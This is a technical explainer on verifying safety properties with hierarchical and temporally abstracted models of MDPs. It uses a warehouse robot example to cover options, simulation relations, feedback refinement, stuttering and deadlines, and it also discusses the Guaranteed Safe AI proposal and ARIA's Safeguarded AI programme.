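# Verifying safety with hierarchical and temporally abstracted models

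## What has to be verified, and how a hierarchy could reduce it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. The proof is always about a model of the system, and a detailed model of anything that moves around in the world tends to have far too many states for a program to check one by one. One response is hierarchical verification, which proves the requirement for a smaller, coarse model, in which one state stands for many states of the detailed, fine model or one action stands for many of its steps. Determining whether the proof also holds for the fine model is a separate and harder problem.

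Part of the interest in such methods comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers prove quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems relative to a world model, which predicts how an environment responds to actions. This approach works only if a program can analyse the world model.

### The model and the requirement

Take a warehouse with 12 rooms in a 3 by 4 grid. Each room is 20 by 20 cells, and a doorway joins every pair of adjacent rooms. Each room has its own obstacle, say a forklift, that wanders around but never leaves the room. A robot has to carry a load from one corner of the building to a bay in the opposite corner without hitting anything.

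The usual model for a problem like this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in each next state s′. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects the future. In the warehouse, the state consists of the robot's cell and the cell of every forklift. The robot can move one cell in any of four directions or wait. The next state is uncertain because wheels slip and forklifts are unpredictable.

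A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. *Compositional planning in Markov decision processes* (Liu and Fu, 2018) sets out the standard formalism, in which fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which moves between states by chance alone. The probability of a collision is well defined in a Markov chain.

The robot's task is a reach-avoid property, meaning that it must reach a target set without visiting an unsafe set on the way. Liu and Fu write this as "not unsafe until goal". Safety alone would be a weaker requirement, since a robot that never left its charging cupboard could meet it. Liu and Fu make every goal state and every unsafe state absorbing (once there, the process stays there) and give a reward of 1 on entering the goal, so that the expected total reward equals the probability of success.

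Their formulation also allows a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, and with a discount the equality fails. At a factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to arrive on its 138th move scores about 0.25. That score is not a safety probability, though much of reinforcement learning uses discounted values of this kind.

### What a probabilistic model checker computes

A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates the highest or lowest probability with which any policy for an MDP satisfies a given property. The highest is useful for designing the robot's controller, while the lowest matters once the controller is fixed and the remaining choices are outside anyone's control, such as those of a forklift driver with unknown habits.

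Write x(s) for the highest probability of success from state s. It is 1 in a goal state and 0 in an unsafe one, and everywhere else it satisfies

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. A common way to solve this is value iteration. The program starts with 0 in every state outside the goal and recomputes each value from its successors, over and over. After k sweeps, x(s) is the best probability of succeeding within k steps, so the numbers climb towards the answer from below. Stopping early is harmless for a claim like "the robot can succeed with probability at least 0.95". For an upper bound on the chance of collision, the same habit errs in the dangerous direction, and the checker needs a second calculation that comes down from above.

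Unlike a batch of simulated runs, the result covers every run the model allows. It remains a result about the model.

### Two separate costs

The calculation keeps one number for each state, which is a combination of robot and forklift positions. The robot can be in any of 12 × 400 = 4,800 cells. Each of the twelve forklifts can be in any of the 400 cells of its own room, regardless of where the others are, so the forklifts have 400^12 possible arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^31. The total is 4,800 × 400^12, or roughly 8 × 10^34 states. At eight bytes per number, a single table of values would fill more than 6 × 10^35 bytes.

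This is usually called state explosion. One more forklift multiplies the number of states by 400, so a faster computer helps very little. Some model checkers store regular models in compressed form, which lets them handle much larger models, but the computed values may not compress as well as the model does.

The requirement can also increase the number of states. If the robot must visit a certain shelf before it goes to the bay, the state has to record whether it has done so, which doubles the number of states. Liu and Fu warn that this extra memory can grow exponentially with the length of the requirement, and doubly exponentially for some logics.

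The number of steps also adds to the computation required. The building measures 60 by 80 cells, so a trip from corner to corner takes at least 138 moves. Each sweep of value iteration extends the lookahead by one step, so the value of the starting state stays at 0 for the first 137 sweeps. A planner that searches through sequences of actions needs much more computation, because five actions over 138 steps give about 3 × 10^96 sequences.

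Confidence in the model also falls as runs get longer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, we can be at least (1 − ε)^n confident that a policy proven to meet its specification in the model will also meet it over n real steps. With an ε of 0.001, this bound falls to 0.87 after 138 steps.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, went after the steps. They extended the notion of an action to what they called an option, which consists of

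- a start set, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy to follow while the option runs;
- a stopping rule, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

"Leave room 5 by the east door" is an option. Its start set is every state with the robot in room 5. Its policy steers the robot around the forklift to the door, and its stopping probability is 1 once the robot is through the door or has collided, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks* (2022) omits the start set and describes an option as a way of behaving plus a way of stopping. Keeping the start set is useful for verification because it specifies where a guarantee about the option applies.

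Options take varying amounts of time, so the time between decisions varies too. When the robot is halfway across room 5, where it goes next depends on both its position and the option it is executing. But when one option has ended and the next has not yet begun, the chance of each end state and each duration depends only on the current state and the option chosen. A process that is Markov at its decision moments, with gaps of random length between them, is called semi-Markov. An MDP together with a set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, and Sutton and colleagues built their theory on that fact.

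The model of an option o is a table of probabilities p(s′, k | s, o), which give the chance that o, begun in s, ends in s′ after exactly k steps. For a reach-avoid property with no deadline, summing over k gives an ordinary MDP, called a macro-MDP, in which each transition is a complete crossing of a room. If the robot has to arrive within 200 steps, the table must keep the durations k. In both cases, collision must be one of the end states, because the table would otherwise omit collisions that happen between the doors.

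The corner-to-corner trip now takes six options, five to cross doorways and one to reach the bay. Each crossing offers a choice of at most four doors, so there are at most 1,024 routes of that length. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), adds that models of extended behaviours need to be applied fewer times to cover the same horizon, so less model error builds up.

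That last benefit depends on how the option model is built. If someone learns a model of a crossing directly and it is wrong one time in a thousand, the confidence over six crossings is 0.994. If they instead build it by chaining 23 one-step predictions, each wrong one time in a thousand, the confidence drops back to 0.87, because the one-step errors still accumulate inside the option.

A fixed set of options may also exclude the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door which needs an unusual push and jiggle. This limitation is less serious for a safety claim, because a policy made of options is still a policy of the fine model. The robot can therefore achieve the policy's exact success probability, although that may be below the optimum. The guarantee covers only a controller that sticks to those options, and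 it lapses if the controller improvises even one manoeuvre.

Options can also be reused when a specification changes. Liu and Fu point out that even a small change may force the designer to compute a new policy from scratch. With options, a new delivery bay changes the last leg and the small coarse problem, but not the crossings.

### Grouping time and grouping states

An option changes what counts as an action but leaves the states unchanged. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks* explicitly distinguishes temporal abstraction from state abstraction and addresses only temporally abstract models.

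The warehouse has 17 doorways, 9 between rooms in the same row and 8 between rows. The robot can pass through each in two directions, so there are 34 ways of entering a room. If the robot makes decisions only when it enters a room, each decision state must still include the positions of all twelve forklifts. That gives 34 × 400^12 decision states, or about 5.7 × 10^32, which is some 141 times fewer than before but still far too many to check. Computing the options' own models would also still require working through the original 8 × 10^34 states.

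Grouping states without grouping time causes a different problem. Suppose the coarse model has 12 states, one per room, but keeps the single-cell moves. Whether a move east takes the robot out of room 5 depends on which cell it is in, and the coarse state doesn't record the cell. The transition probabilities therefore depend on more than the current coarse state, so the coarse model is not an MDP of the fine system in any straightforward sense.

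The two kinds of grouping work better together. Each room becomes a region, a set of fine states that the coarse model treats as one place, and each coarse action is a room crossing. The coarse state must also record which door the robot came in by, because a crossing from the west door carries different risks from one that starts in the north. The coarse model therefore has 34 macro-states instead of 12, one for each doorway and direction (plus the absorbing states for arrival and collision, and the starting position).

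| Model | What a state records | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Fine model, all forklifts jointly | Robot's cell, 12 forklift cells | 4,800 × 400^12 ≈ 8 × 10^34 |
| The same, with decisions only at doorways | Doorway and direction, 12 forklift cells | 34 × 400^12 ≈ 5.7 × 10^32 |
| One room | Robot's cell, one forklift cell | 400 × 400 = 160,000 |
| Twelve rooms, separately | As above, room by room | 1,920,000 |
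| Coarse model | Doorway and direction | 34 |

The checker has to solve each room once for every door the robot might leave by. Each room has two, three or four doors, which makes 34 problems of 160,000 states each across all the rooms. A laptop can solve these, along with one more for the last leg and the tiny coarse problem.

The number of states falls from 8 × 10^34 to under two million, a factor of about 4 × 10^28. Nearly all of the reduction comes from treating the forklifts one at a time, so the state counts for the twelve rooms are added instead of multiplied. This assumes that forklifts in other rooms can be ignored until the robot enters those rooms.

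Part of that assumption is harmless, because a forklift in room 9 cannot hit a robot in room 5. But the assumption also requires that no forklift react to the robot or to another forklift when it is in another room. If a single dispatch program steers all twelve forklifts, their positions are correlated, and separate room models will not capture that correlation. Each forklift must also stay in its own room, because a room with two forklifts has 400^3 = 64 million states.

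When the robot enters room 6 from the west, the coarse state records the entry but not which of 400 cells the forklift is in. The analyst can assume the worst cell, which is safe but perhaps too pessimistic to be useful, since that cell may be right behind the door. The analyst can instead assume a typical spread of positions, but needs evidence about how forklifts move to justify it.

If a robot leaves a room with the forklift close behind it and turns straight back, the forklift is almost certainly near the door, but the coarse state does not record this. Recording the forklift's cell at entry would take only 34 × 400 = 13,600 macro-states, but the coarse model would then need probabilities for that cell, which depend on how long ago the robot was last in the room. The transfer is sound if a property proved of the coarse model is certain to hold of the fine one within a stated bound, and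 the state count alone is no evidence of that.

### World models that a verifier can analyse

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues has a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. In the warehouse example, these three components are the MDP, the reach-avoid property and the model checker. The proposal is much more ambitious than that example. Its world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possible effects. For human behaviour, they suggest using a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the specification is met for every behaviour in the set. The modeller then doesn't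 have to predict people precisely, but the verifier has more to check.

They discuss models with several levels only briefly. They write that a more abstract state space may make verification more tractable, at some loss of accuracy. The most ambitious world models they consider would be provably sound abstractions of the laws of physics. They expect these to be immensely complex computationally, and suggest building them from approximate modules, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. For the verifier, they recommend splitting the proof into obligations on separate components, divided by space, time or both. The split into rooms and crossings is of this kind. They caution that some AI components have no formal specification, so someone has to work out what each component must guarantee to the components it interacts with.

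They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue, among other replies, that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This seems to answer only half of the objection, because an accurate model may still have 10^34 states. A planner can succeed by considering only a few promising lines of action, but a proof has to cover everything that could happen along the way.

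The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this work through Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme that Dalrymple launched. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it was dropping the search for a dedicated machine-learning team because it now expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive soon by default. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18m set aside for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof, and concedes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

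The applications have shifted from physical systems to software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, a planned second call for cyber-physical projects will not go ahead, although existing projects will run to completion, and eight cybersecurity projects share £22m. A rolling call for a few more has a first cut-off of 31 October 2026, according to the programme's funding page. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still lists control of physical systems among the later targets, so something like the warehouse robot is only postponed.

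Work on the models themselves continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active theory projects on stochastic modelling and verification at York and on certificates for temporal logic at Birmingham. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced a project under Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker that would apply PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to AI systems that manage business processes. Ammann's approach to scale relies mostly on automated proof search rather than hierarchy. She writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and she hopes that AI agents will search for proofs while a small trusted program checks them. The agents might also search for neural certificates, which are learned functions whose existence implies that the property holds and which are much easier to check than to find. Such a certificate can let the checker avoid examining every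 state, but someone still has to supply the model, which Ammann argues in her thesis should be compositional.

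## When a proof about the coarse model holds for the fine one

A proof about the warehouse's 34 doorway states applies to the robot only if some relation links those states to the 8 × 10^34 fine ones. The relation needed depends on the claim. A relation that transfers "the robot never hits anything" to the fine model may not transfer "the robot can reach the bay", and designing a controller on the coarse model requires a stricter relation than either claim does.

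### Simulation and bisimulation

Leave probabilities aside for a moment. A coarse model simulates a fine one if we can match fine states with coarse states so that

- every fine starting state has a coarse starting state as its match;
- matching states carry the same labels, such as "unsafe" or "goal";
- whenever the fine system can move from s to s′, and t matches s, the coarse system can move from t to some t′ that matches s′.

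The third condition lets us match any fine run with a coarse run that has the same label at every step. So if no coarse run reaches an unsafe state, no fine run does.

A robot moves among five cells, a, b, c, d and h, where h is an open hatch. Its only moves are from a to b, from b to c and from d to h, and it can also wait in any cell. It starts in a, so it never reaches h. If we group a, b and c into one region and leave d and h on their own, the coarse model has no route from the start to the hatch, which proves that the fine model is safe too. If we instead group a with b and c with d, the coarse model has the route {a, b} → {c, d} → h, because the robot can move from b to c and from d to h. Both coarse models simulate the fine one, so they would include any real route to the hatch, but the second raises a false alarm because it also includes a route the robot can't follow. Counterexample-guided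 refinement responds to such alarms by splitting the group responsible.

Bisimulation requires the match to hold in both directions, so every coarse move out of t must also be possible from every fine state that matches t. The grouping {a, b, c}, {d}, {h} passes this test. The other grouping fails because {c, d} has a move to the hatch and c does not. Under a bisimulation, a reachability claim is true of the coarse model exactly when it is true of the fine one.

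### Bounds on probabilities

For MDPs, *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) requires that for every distribution μ over next states available in a fine state, the matching coarse state has a distribution μ′ with μ(A) ≤ μ′(A) for every closed set A. A set is closed if it contains every state that matches a state in it. A bisimulation requires μ(A) = μ′(A).

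They prove that, under such a simulation, if the coarse model reaches a bad state with probability at most p under every policy, the fine model does too. The result also covers "until" properties such as "not unsafe until goal", so it gives an upper bound on the robot's chance of success. If the maximum in the coarse model is 0.95, no policy in the fine model can do better than 0.95, though there may be no policy that does as well.

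The inequality is there because the probabilities in a distribution can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1 in both models, lower bounds also transfer, because every fine policy then has a coarse counterpart that visits each label with the same probabilities. The fine minimum and maximum therefore both lie within the coarse range.

That range can be very wide. Suppose a lane has two cells. In the first, the robot collides with probability 0.02 and otherwise moves to the second, where it collides with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves by the door. Its chance of a collision is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021. If the two cells are merged, Chadha and Viswanathan give the merged state the transitions of both, so a coarse policy can pick either cell's distribution at every step. Always picking the first eventually causes a collision with probability 1, while picking the second gives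 0.001. The coarse range therefore runs from 0.001 to 1, which contains the true value but is too wide to be useful. Summarising the lane as a single crossing from its first cell removes the loop and gives the exact probability.

The definition also determines how to handle a forklift whose position the coarse state omits. Suppose the chance of a collision during a crossing ranges from 0 to 0.05, depending on the forklift's cell, and averages 0.001. For a simulation, the coarse entry state must match the fine state for each of the 400 cells, so the checker must allow for 0.05. Over six crossings, this gives an upper bound of about 0.26. Using the average would give 0.006, but the fine state with the forklift right behind the door would then have no match, so 0.006 would not be a valid upper bound on the collision probability.

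A simulation is enough to carry an upper bound from the coarse model to the fine one, but it isn't necessary. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) shows that one system can satisfy every safety property that another satisfies in PCTL, a standard logic for probability bounds, without any strong probabilistic simulation between them. Failing to find a simulation therefore doesn't show that the fine system is unsafe. For systems whose controller observes only part of the state, *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (2017) defines a "safe simulation" that preserves safety bounds over a finite number of steps.

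All these definitions require exact matches. If the floor slips with probability 0.010 on one side of a room and 0.011 on the other, mirror-image cells are no longer bisimilar. Approximate versions of simulation allow such differences, but add an error margin to the guarantee.

### Showing that the robot can reach the goal

"The robot can reach the bay" means that at least one run reaches it. Simulation doesn't guarantee that a proof of this for the coarse model holds for the fine one, because the coarse model may contain runs that the fine model lacks. The proof carries over only with a match in the opposite direction, from coarse moves to fine ones.

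A coarse model can keep two sets of transitions. It has a *may* transition from region A to region B if at least one state in A has a route into B, and a *must* transition if every state in A has one. Suppose that shelving cuts room 6 into a west half and an east half, with no way through. The robot can get from room 5 into the west half, and from the east half into room 7. There are may transitions from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7, but the robot can't get from 5 to 7 through room 6. There is no must transition from 6 to 7, because the cells in the west half have no route there.

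Must transitions can be chained safely because a must transition from room 6 to room 7 guarantees that the robot can reach room 7 from any cell in room 6. So an analyst checks "never" claims on the may transitions and "can" claims on the must transitions. If there is a route through the may transitions but none through the must transitions, the coarse model doesn't show whether the robot can reach its destination.

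Planning researchers met the same problem in practice. A hierarchical planner picks a high-level plan before filling in the details, and its work is wasted if the details turn out to be impossible. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) names the condition that prevents this. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one without changing the abstract plan. The paper also gives syntactic conditions on the planning problem that guarantee the property and that a program can check in polynomial time.

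Downward refinement applies only "whenever a detailed solution exists", so if the bay is walled off, a hierarchy can have the property and still produce an abstract plan for reaching it. A verifier therefore needs a separate argument that some detailed solution exists. Must transitions supply that argument, but downward refinement alone does not.

In *Hierarchical Planning for Mobile Manipulation*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell give an example of a hierarchy without the downward refinement property. A one-armed robot has to move a cookbook from the counter to the shelf and a remote control from the shelf to the coffee table. If the high-level plan starts with the cookbook, the book blocks the remote and the rest of the plan is impossible. Their planner for a household robot interleaved high-level and low-level planning to avoid such plans. Because it lacked the property, it had to refine each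 high-level plan down to motor commands to determine whether the plan was feasible, and it became prohibitively slow beyond about five objects. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, concede that the requirement is strong and that few practical hierarchies meet it.

A stronger condition makes the search for a low-level plan much smaller. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) relates two descriptions of an agent, written in a logic of actions, by a form of bisimulation. If the relation holds, the planner can refine the actions of a high-level plan one at a time, and any choice of refinements achieves the goal. If each of six crossings can be carried out in 50 ways, the planner examines at most 300 refinements, while a search through all combinations would have to cover 50^6, or about 16 billion. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic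 Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) extends the framework to actions with uncertain outcomes, so that a high-level strategy that works whatever happens has a low-level refinement that does too.

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proposed angelic semantics as a way to get the property without such a tight match. It describes a high-level action by the set of states that the agent can reach through some way of carrying it out. It is "angelic" because the agent itself will make the remaining choices, in its own interest. Finding the exact set of reachable states usually takes too much computation, so, as Wolfe and colleagues explain, the planner uses approximate descriptions that bound the set from above and below.

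Suppose that "drive to the loading strip" can actually end in any of cells 1 to 4, that the lower description lists only cells 2 and 3, and that the upper one lists cells 1 to 6. If the load has to end up in cell 3, the plan certainly has a working refinement. If it has to end up in cell 7, the planner can drop the plan at once. If it has to end up in cell 4 or 5, the descriptions don't show whether the plan can work, so the planner has to look at the details. The planner can chain these descriptions over a sequence of actions, and a plan that passes the lower test is proven to work. The algorithms built on this commit only to such plans, which gives them the downward refinement property.

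The angelic reading is right for choices the robot makes. It would be dangerously optimistic for a forklift driver's choices, because the analysis would assume that the driver always moves out of the way.

### Relations for controllers

Designing a controller involves both kinds of choice, because the robot picks a command and the environment then determines the outcome. Ordinary simulation does not distinguish between them. Suppose that on a wet patch of floor, the command "east" may take the robot either to the door or into a pit. A coarse model that lets the planner choose between a transition to the door and one to the pit still simulates the fine system, so it can be used to prove that some danger is absent. But a planner using it to design a controller would select the transition to the door, which the real robot cannot do.

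In *Alternating Refinement Relations*, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues treat each step as a move in a game between components, and relate systems by what each component can enforce. For a controller, the resulting condition is called alternating simulation. It requires that for every command available in the coarse state, the matching fine state has a command whose every possible outcome matches some outcome of the coarse command. Then, if a coarse controller wins against every coarse outcome, some fine controller wins against every fine outcome.

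When an alternating simulation relates the two models, a proof about the coarse model establishes that a controller exists for the fine one, but that controller may be impossible to build. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) illustrates this with a three-state system. The goal is to reach state 1, where the system then stays. In state 2, command 1 leads to state 1 and command 0 has no effect. In state 3, command 0 leads to state 1 and command 1 has no effect. The coarse model merges states 2 and 3 and has a command that leads from the merged state to state 1. The alternating simulation holds because each fine state has a command that works, but a controller whose sensor reports only "2 or 3" cannot determine which command to use.

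In their other example, one fine state matches two coarse states, and which of the two the coarse run is in depends on where it came from. A coarse controller that seems to have no memory can therefore respond to the past. To do the same in the fine system, the controller has to run the coarse model alongside it. Reissig and colleagues note that such models can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

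Their remedy is the feedback refinement relation, which adds two demands for every matching pair of a fine state x and a coarse state z:

- every command the coarse model permits in z is also possible in x;
- if that same command can take x to x′, then every coarse state that matches x′ must be a possible successor of z.

The fine controller now uses the coarse controller's own command, and it needs only a sensor that reports a matching coarse state. Reissig and colleagues prove that the real system then satisfies any property of state sequences that the coarse controller enforces. They also prove that the match must be a feedback refinement relation if every coarse controller is to work through such a sensor.

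The stricter relation can rule out controllers that work. In the three-state example, the merged state must now have itself and state 1 as possible successors under both commands, so the coarse model contains a run that never leaves the merged state. Yet a controller with no sensor could send command 0 and then command 1, and the system would be in state 1 after two steps from either starting point. The coarse model is sound, but it can't be used to prove that this controller reaches state 1.

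For options, the requirement that commands be possible constrains the start sets. If the coarse model permits "leave by the east door" anywhere in room 5, the option's start set must contain every fine state in room 5. Choosing among options then requires only the coarse state. The option's own policy must still be designed, and it needs finer sensing because it steers around the forklift cell by cell. Reissig and colleagues count this as a drawback of hierarchical control, and they describe designing such low-level controllers for general nonlinear systems as an open problem.

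Games are also used when the model has probabilities. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) turns a probabilistic program into a coarse two-player game and uses it to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a set of states. In such games, one player makes the system's own choices, and the other chooses which fine state within the region the system is in. If the second player works against the robot, the robot can achieve a probability of success at least as high as the game's value. If the two cooperate, the value is an upper bound on the robot's probability of success. The gap between the two values shows how much precision the grouping loses.

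Many of these relations can be composed, so a proof about a coarse model can carry down through several levels if the relation holds between each level and the next. Reissig and colleagues prove that feedback refinement relations compose, and Chadha and Viswanathan prove the same for their simulations.

### What an option does between its endpoints

So far, every coarse step has stood for a single step or a route whose intermediate states we could ignore, but with options we can't ignore them. Suppose a corridor has five cells, and cell 3 is unsafe because it lies under a press. The option "go to the far end" starts in cell 1, passes through cells 2, 3 and 4, and stops in cell 5. The coarse model has one transition, from 1 to 5, and both cells are safe. A checker that examines only the coarse states will prove that the robot never enters an unsafe cell, even though it enters cell 3 on every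 run.

None of the relations above prevents this if we apply them only when an option starts or stops, because every start and stop still has a match with the same labels. The problem is that the coarse model treats each option as a single step.

The error can be just as large with probabilities. Suppose the option takes a safe detour with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes under the press. It always ends in cell 5, so a table of end states shows no unsafe states. After six crossings, the probability that the robot has been under the press at least once is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 0.47, but the coarse model gives 0.

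The fix is to label the transition with every cell the run may visit. The transition from 1 to 5 then carries the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which contains an unsafe cell, so the checker rejects it. An analyst who doesn't know the exact set can use a larger set that contains it and risk only a false alarm. When probabilities matter, the option should stop as soon as it enters an unsafe cell, as the warehouse options do after a collision, so that "unsafe" appears among its end states with probability 0.1.

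To show that the robot passes a weighing station, the analyst needs to know which places every run of the option visits, because a set of places that a run may visit doesn't prove that it visits any particular one. The label also doesn't record order. If a crossing may pass both the shelf and the bay, the label doesn't show whether the robot visited the shelf first. For a requirement about order, the coarse transition has to record how far the run had progressed through the requirement when the option stopped.

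### Stuttering and the "next" operator

A coarse model can drop some of what happens inside an option. If the only labels are room names, 23 steps through room 5 produce the label "room 5" 23 times in a row, and one copy is enough. This repetition is called stuttering. Two sequences are stuttering equivalent if they differ only in how many times in a row each element occurs, with at least one copy left in place.

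*Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance* (Merz, 2026), a machine-checked version of the theory, gives two examples. Repeating abbccca forever is equivalent to repeating aaaabc forever, since both reduce to abc repeated. Repeating abac is not equivalent to repeating aaaabcc, because the first returns to a before it reaches c. In *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (2020), the sequence p, q, z, z, … is equivalent to p, q, q, z, …, but not to p, z, …, which omits the only q. Likewise, a coarse step in the press example may remove repeated labels but not the only visit to the unsafe cell.

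Requirements about runs are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". LTL also has a "next" operator, which refers to the state one step later, so a formula that uses it can hold in a coarse model but not in a fine one. For example, "Next, the robot is in room 6" can be true in a model that moves the robot a room at a time and false in one that moves it a cell at a time, although both describe the same trip.

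Leslie Lamport argued that such statements don't belong in a specification. He introduced the idea that a specification should be insensitive to stuttering in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983). In *Stuttering Steps*, Lamport (2018) argues that people tend to imagine a global clock that makes a system change state at each tick, but no single clock controls all systems. If each system has its own clock, it becomes hard to say that one specification implements another. A hierarchy has this problem because its coarse model ticks once per room and its fine model once per cell.

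An LTL formula without "next" has the same truth value on any two stuttering-equivalent runs. Peled and Wilke (1997), in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator*, proved the converse, that any LTL property insensitive to stuttering can be written without "next". Avoiding the operator therefore rules out no property that a hierarchy could have preserved, but it can make formulas awkward. *Events in Linear-Time Properties* points out that some formulas with "next" are also insensitive to stuttering, in particular those that use it to mark the moment when something changes, such as a door opening. In one case study of a production cell, 10 of the 14 properties specified needed such events.

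*On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic* (2009) treats a repeated element as removable only if the sequence changes later, so stuttering must be finite. Under this definition, a robot stuck in room 5 forever is not equivalent to one that leaves after 23 steps. "Never unsafe" may hold for both robots, but "eventually at the bay" fails for the stuck one. A coarse transition from room 5 to room 6 can support the "eventually" claim only with a proof that the option stops, or stops with probability 1.

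*Robust Stutter Bisimulation for Abstraction and Controller Synthesis with Disturbance* (2022) uses this treatment of time to synthesise controllers for systems with disturbances, with specifications written in LTL without "next". Each step of its coarse model has the form "stay within the states P, for however long, and then enter T".

### Deadlines

The property "arrive within 200 steps" depends on the number of repetitions, which stuttering equivalence discards, so the coarse transitions have to keep some record of duration.

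Bounds on how long options take are sometimes enough to verify a deadline. If every option takes between 23 and 40 fine steps, six in a row take between 138 and 240, which leaves a 200-step deadline undecided. If none takes more than 33, the total is at most 198 and the deadline holds. Bounds don't give the exact probability of arriving on time, because that depends on how likely each duration is. Less information is needed when the requirement is only that the wait has some bound, which can be left unspecified. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) extends LTL without "next" to such requirements and pairs it with a bounded form of stutter equivalence.

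The table lists the relation that each type of claim needs and what the coarse model must record if its steps are options.

| Claim about the fine model | Relation needed | Extra record when steps are options |
|---|---|---|
| No run reaches an unsafe state | Simulation (may transitions) | Every label a run may visit |
| Under every policy, the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most p | Probabilistic simulation | "Unsafe" as an end state, with its probability |
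| Under every policy, the chance of reaching the goal is at least q | Probabilistic simulation, with probabilities that add up to 1 | Proof that options stop, or the chance that they don't |
| Some run reaches the goal | Must transitions, or an angelic lower description | Labels that the chosen run is certain to visit, if it must pass somewhere on the way |
| A controller that sees the fine state can enforce the property | Alternating simulation | Labels visited on the way; proof that options stop, if there is a goal to reach |
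| A controller that sees only the coarse state can enforce the property | Feedback refinement relation | The same, with start sets that cover the whole region |
| Reachability probabilities are the same in both models | Probabilistic bisimulation | Exact probabilities for every end state, including "unsafe" |
| An LTL property without "next" holds on every run | Simulation up to stuttering | Changes of label in their order; proof that options stop |
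| The robot arrives within k fine steps | Any relation above that fits the claim without its deadline | Durations, or bounds on them |

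## Dividing the state space into regions and choosing options

The warehouse's 12 regions were easy to choose because its walls mark them out. In most systems, which lack such boundaries, the choice of regions determines both the size of the coarse model and how much we can conclude about the real system from a proof about that model.

### Keeping only the boundary

Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (1998), in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, showed how to build a coarse model from any division into regions. The entry states of a region are the states inside it that the system can reach in one step from outside. Its exit states are the states outside it that the system can reach in one step from inside. Every exit state of one region is an entry state of another, and vice versa, so both definitions give the same set of boundary states over all the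 regions. The coarse model keeps only these states.

The coarse model's actions are macro-actions. A macro-action is a policy for one region that runs until the system leaves, so it is an option that may start anywhere in the region and stops at an exit state. For a macro-action π, the coarse model needs

T(s, π, s′) = Σ β^(t−1) · Pr(the system leaves at step t, into s′, having started in s),

where β is the discount factor and the sum runs over t. Without a discount, this is simply the probability of leaving through s′. The numbers for each exit state solve a set of linear equations, with one unknown for each state in the region. Solving them directly takes time proportional to the number of exit states times the cube of the region's size.

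The coarse model is exact for the given macro-actions because it keeps every boundary state separate. Like any fixed set of options, these macro-actions may rule out the best policy, since the controller can't switch between them inside a region.

Hauskrecht and colleagues tried this on a maze of 121 cells and 11 rooms. One sweep of value iteration took 0.045 seconds on the fine model and 0.019 on the coarse one. When they kept all the fine states and added the macro-actions to the ordinary actions, a sweep took 0.12 seconds. That version is certain to contain the best policy, but it doesn't reduce the number of states.

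### When there are too many boundary states

This comparison ignores the forklifts. If each doorway is one cell wide, only 34 of the warehouse's 4,800 cells are boundary cells. If we remove the walls but keep the same 12 squares as regions, the robot can cross a border anywhere, and there are 656 boundary cells. The reduction in the number of cells falls from a factor of 141 to about 7. A square in the middle of the building has 80 exit states instead of 4, so each macro-action there needs 80 sets of equations.

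The share of a region's states that lie on its boundary grows with the number of dimensions. About 19% of the cells in a 20 by 20 square lie on its edge. In a box with 20 values along each side, 47% of the states lie on the boundary in six dimensions and 72% in twelve. A robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, has a twelve-dimensional state space, so dividing it into such boxes would remove little more than a quarter of the states. Doorways help because they are bottlenecks, but dividing a space into boxes doesn't create bottlenecks.

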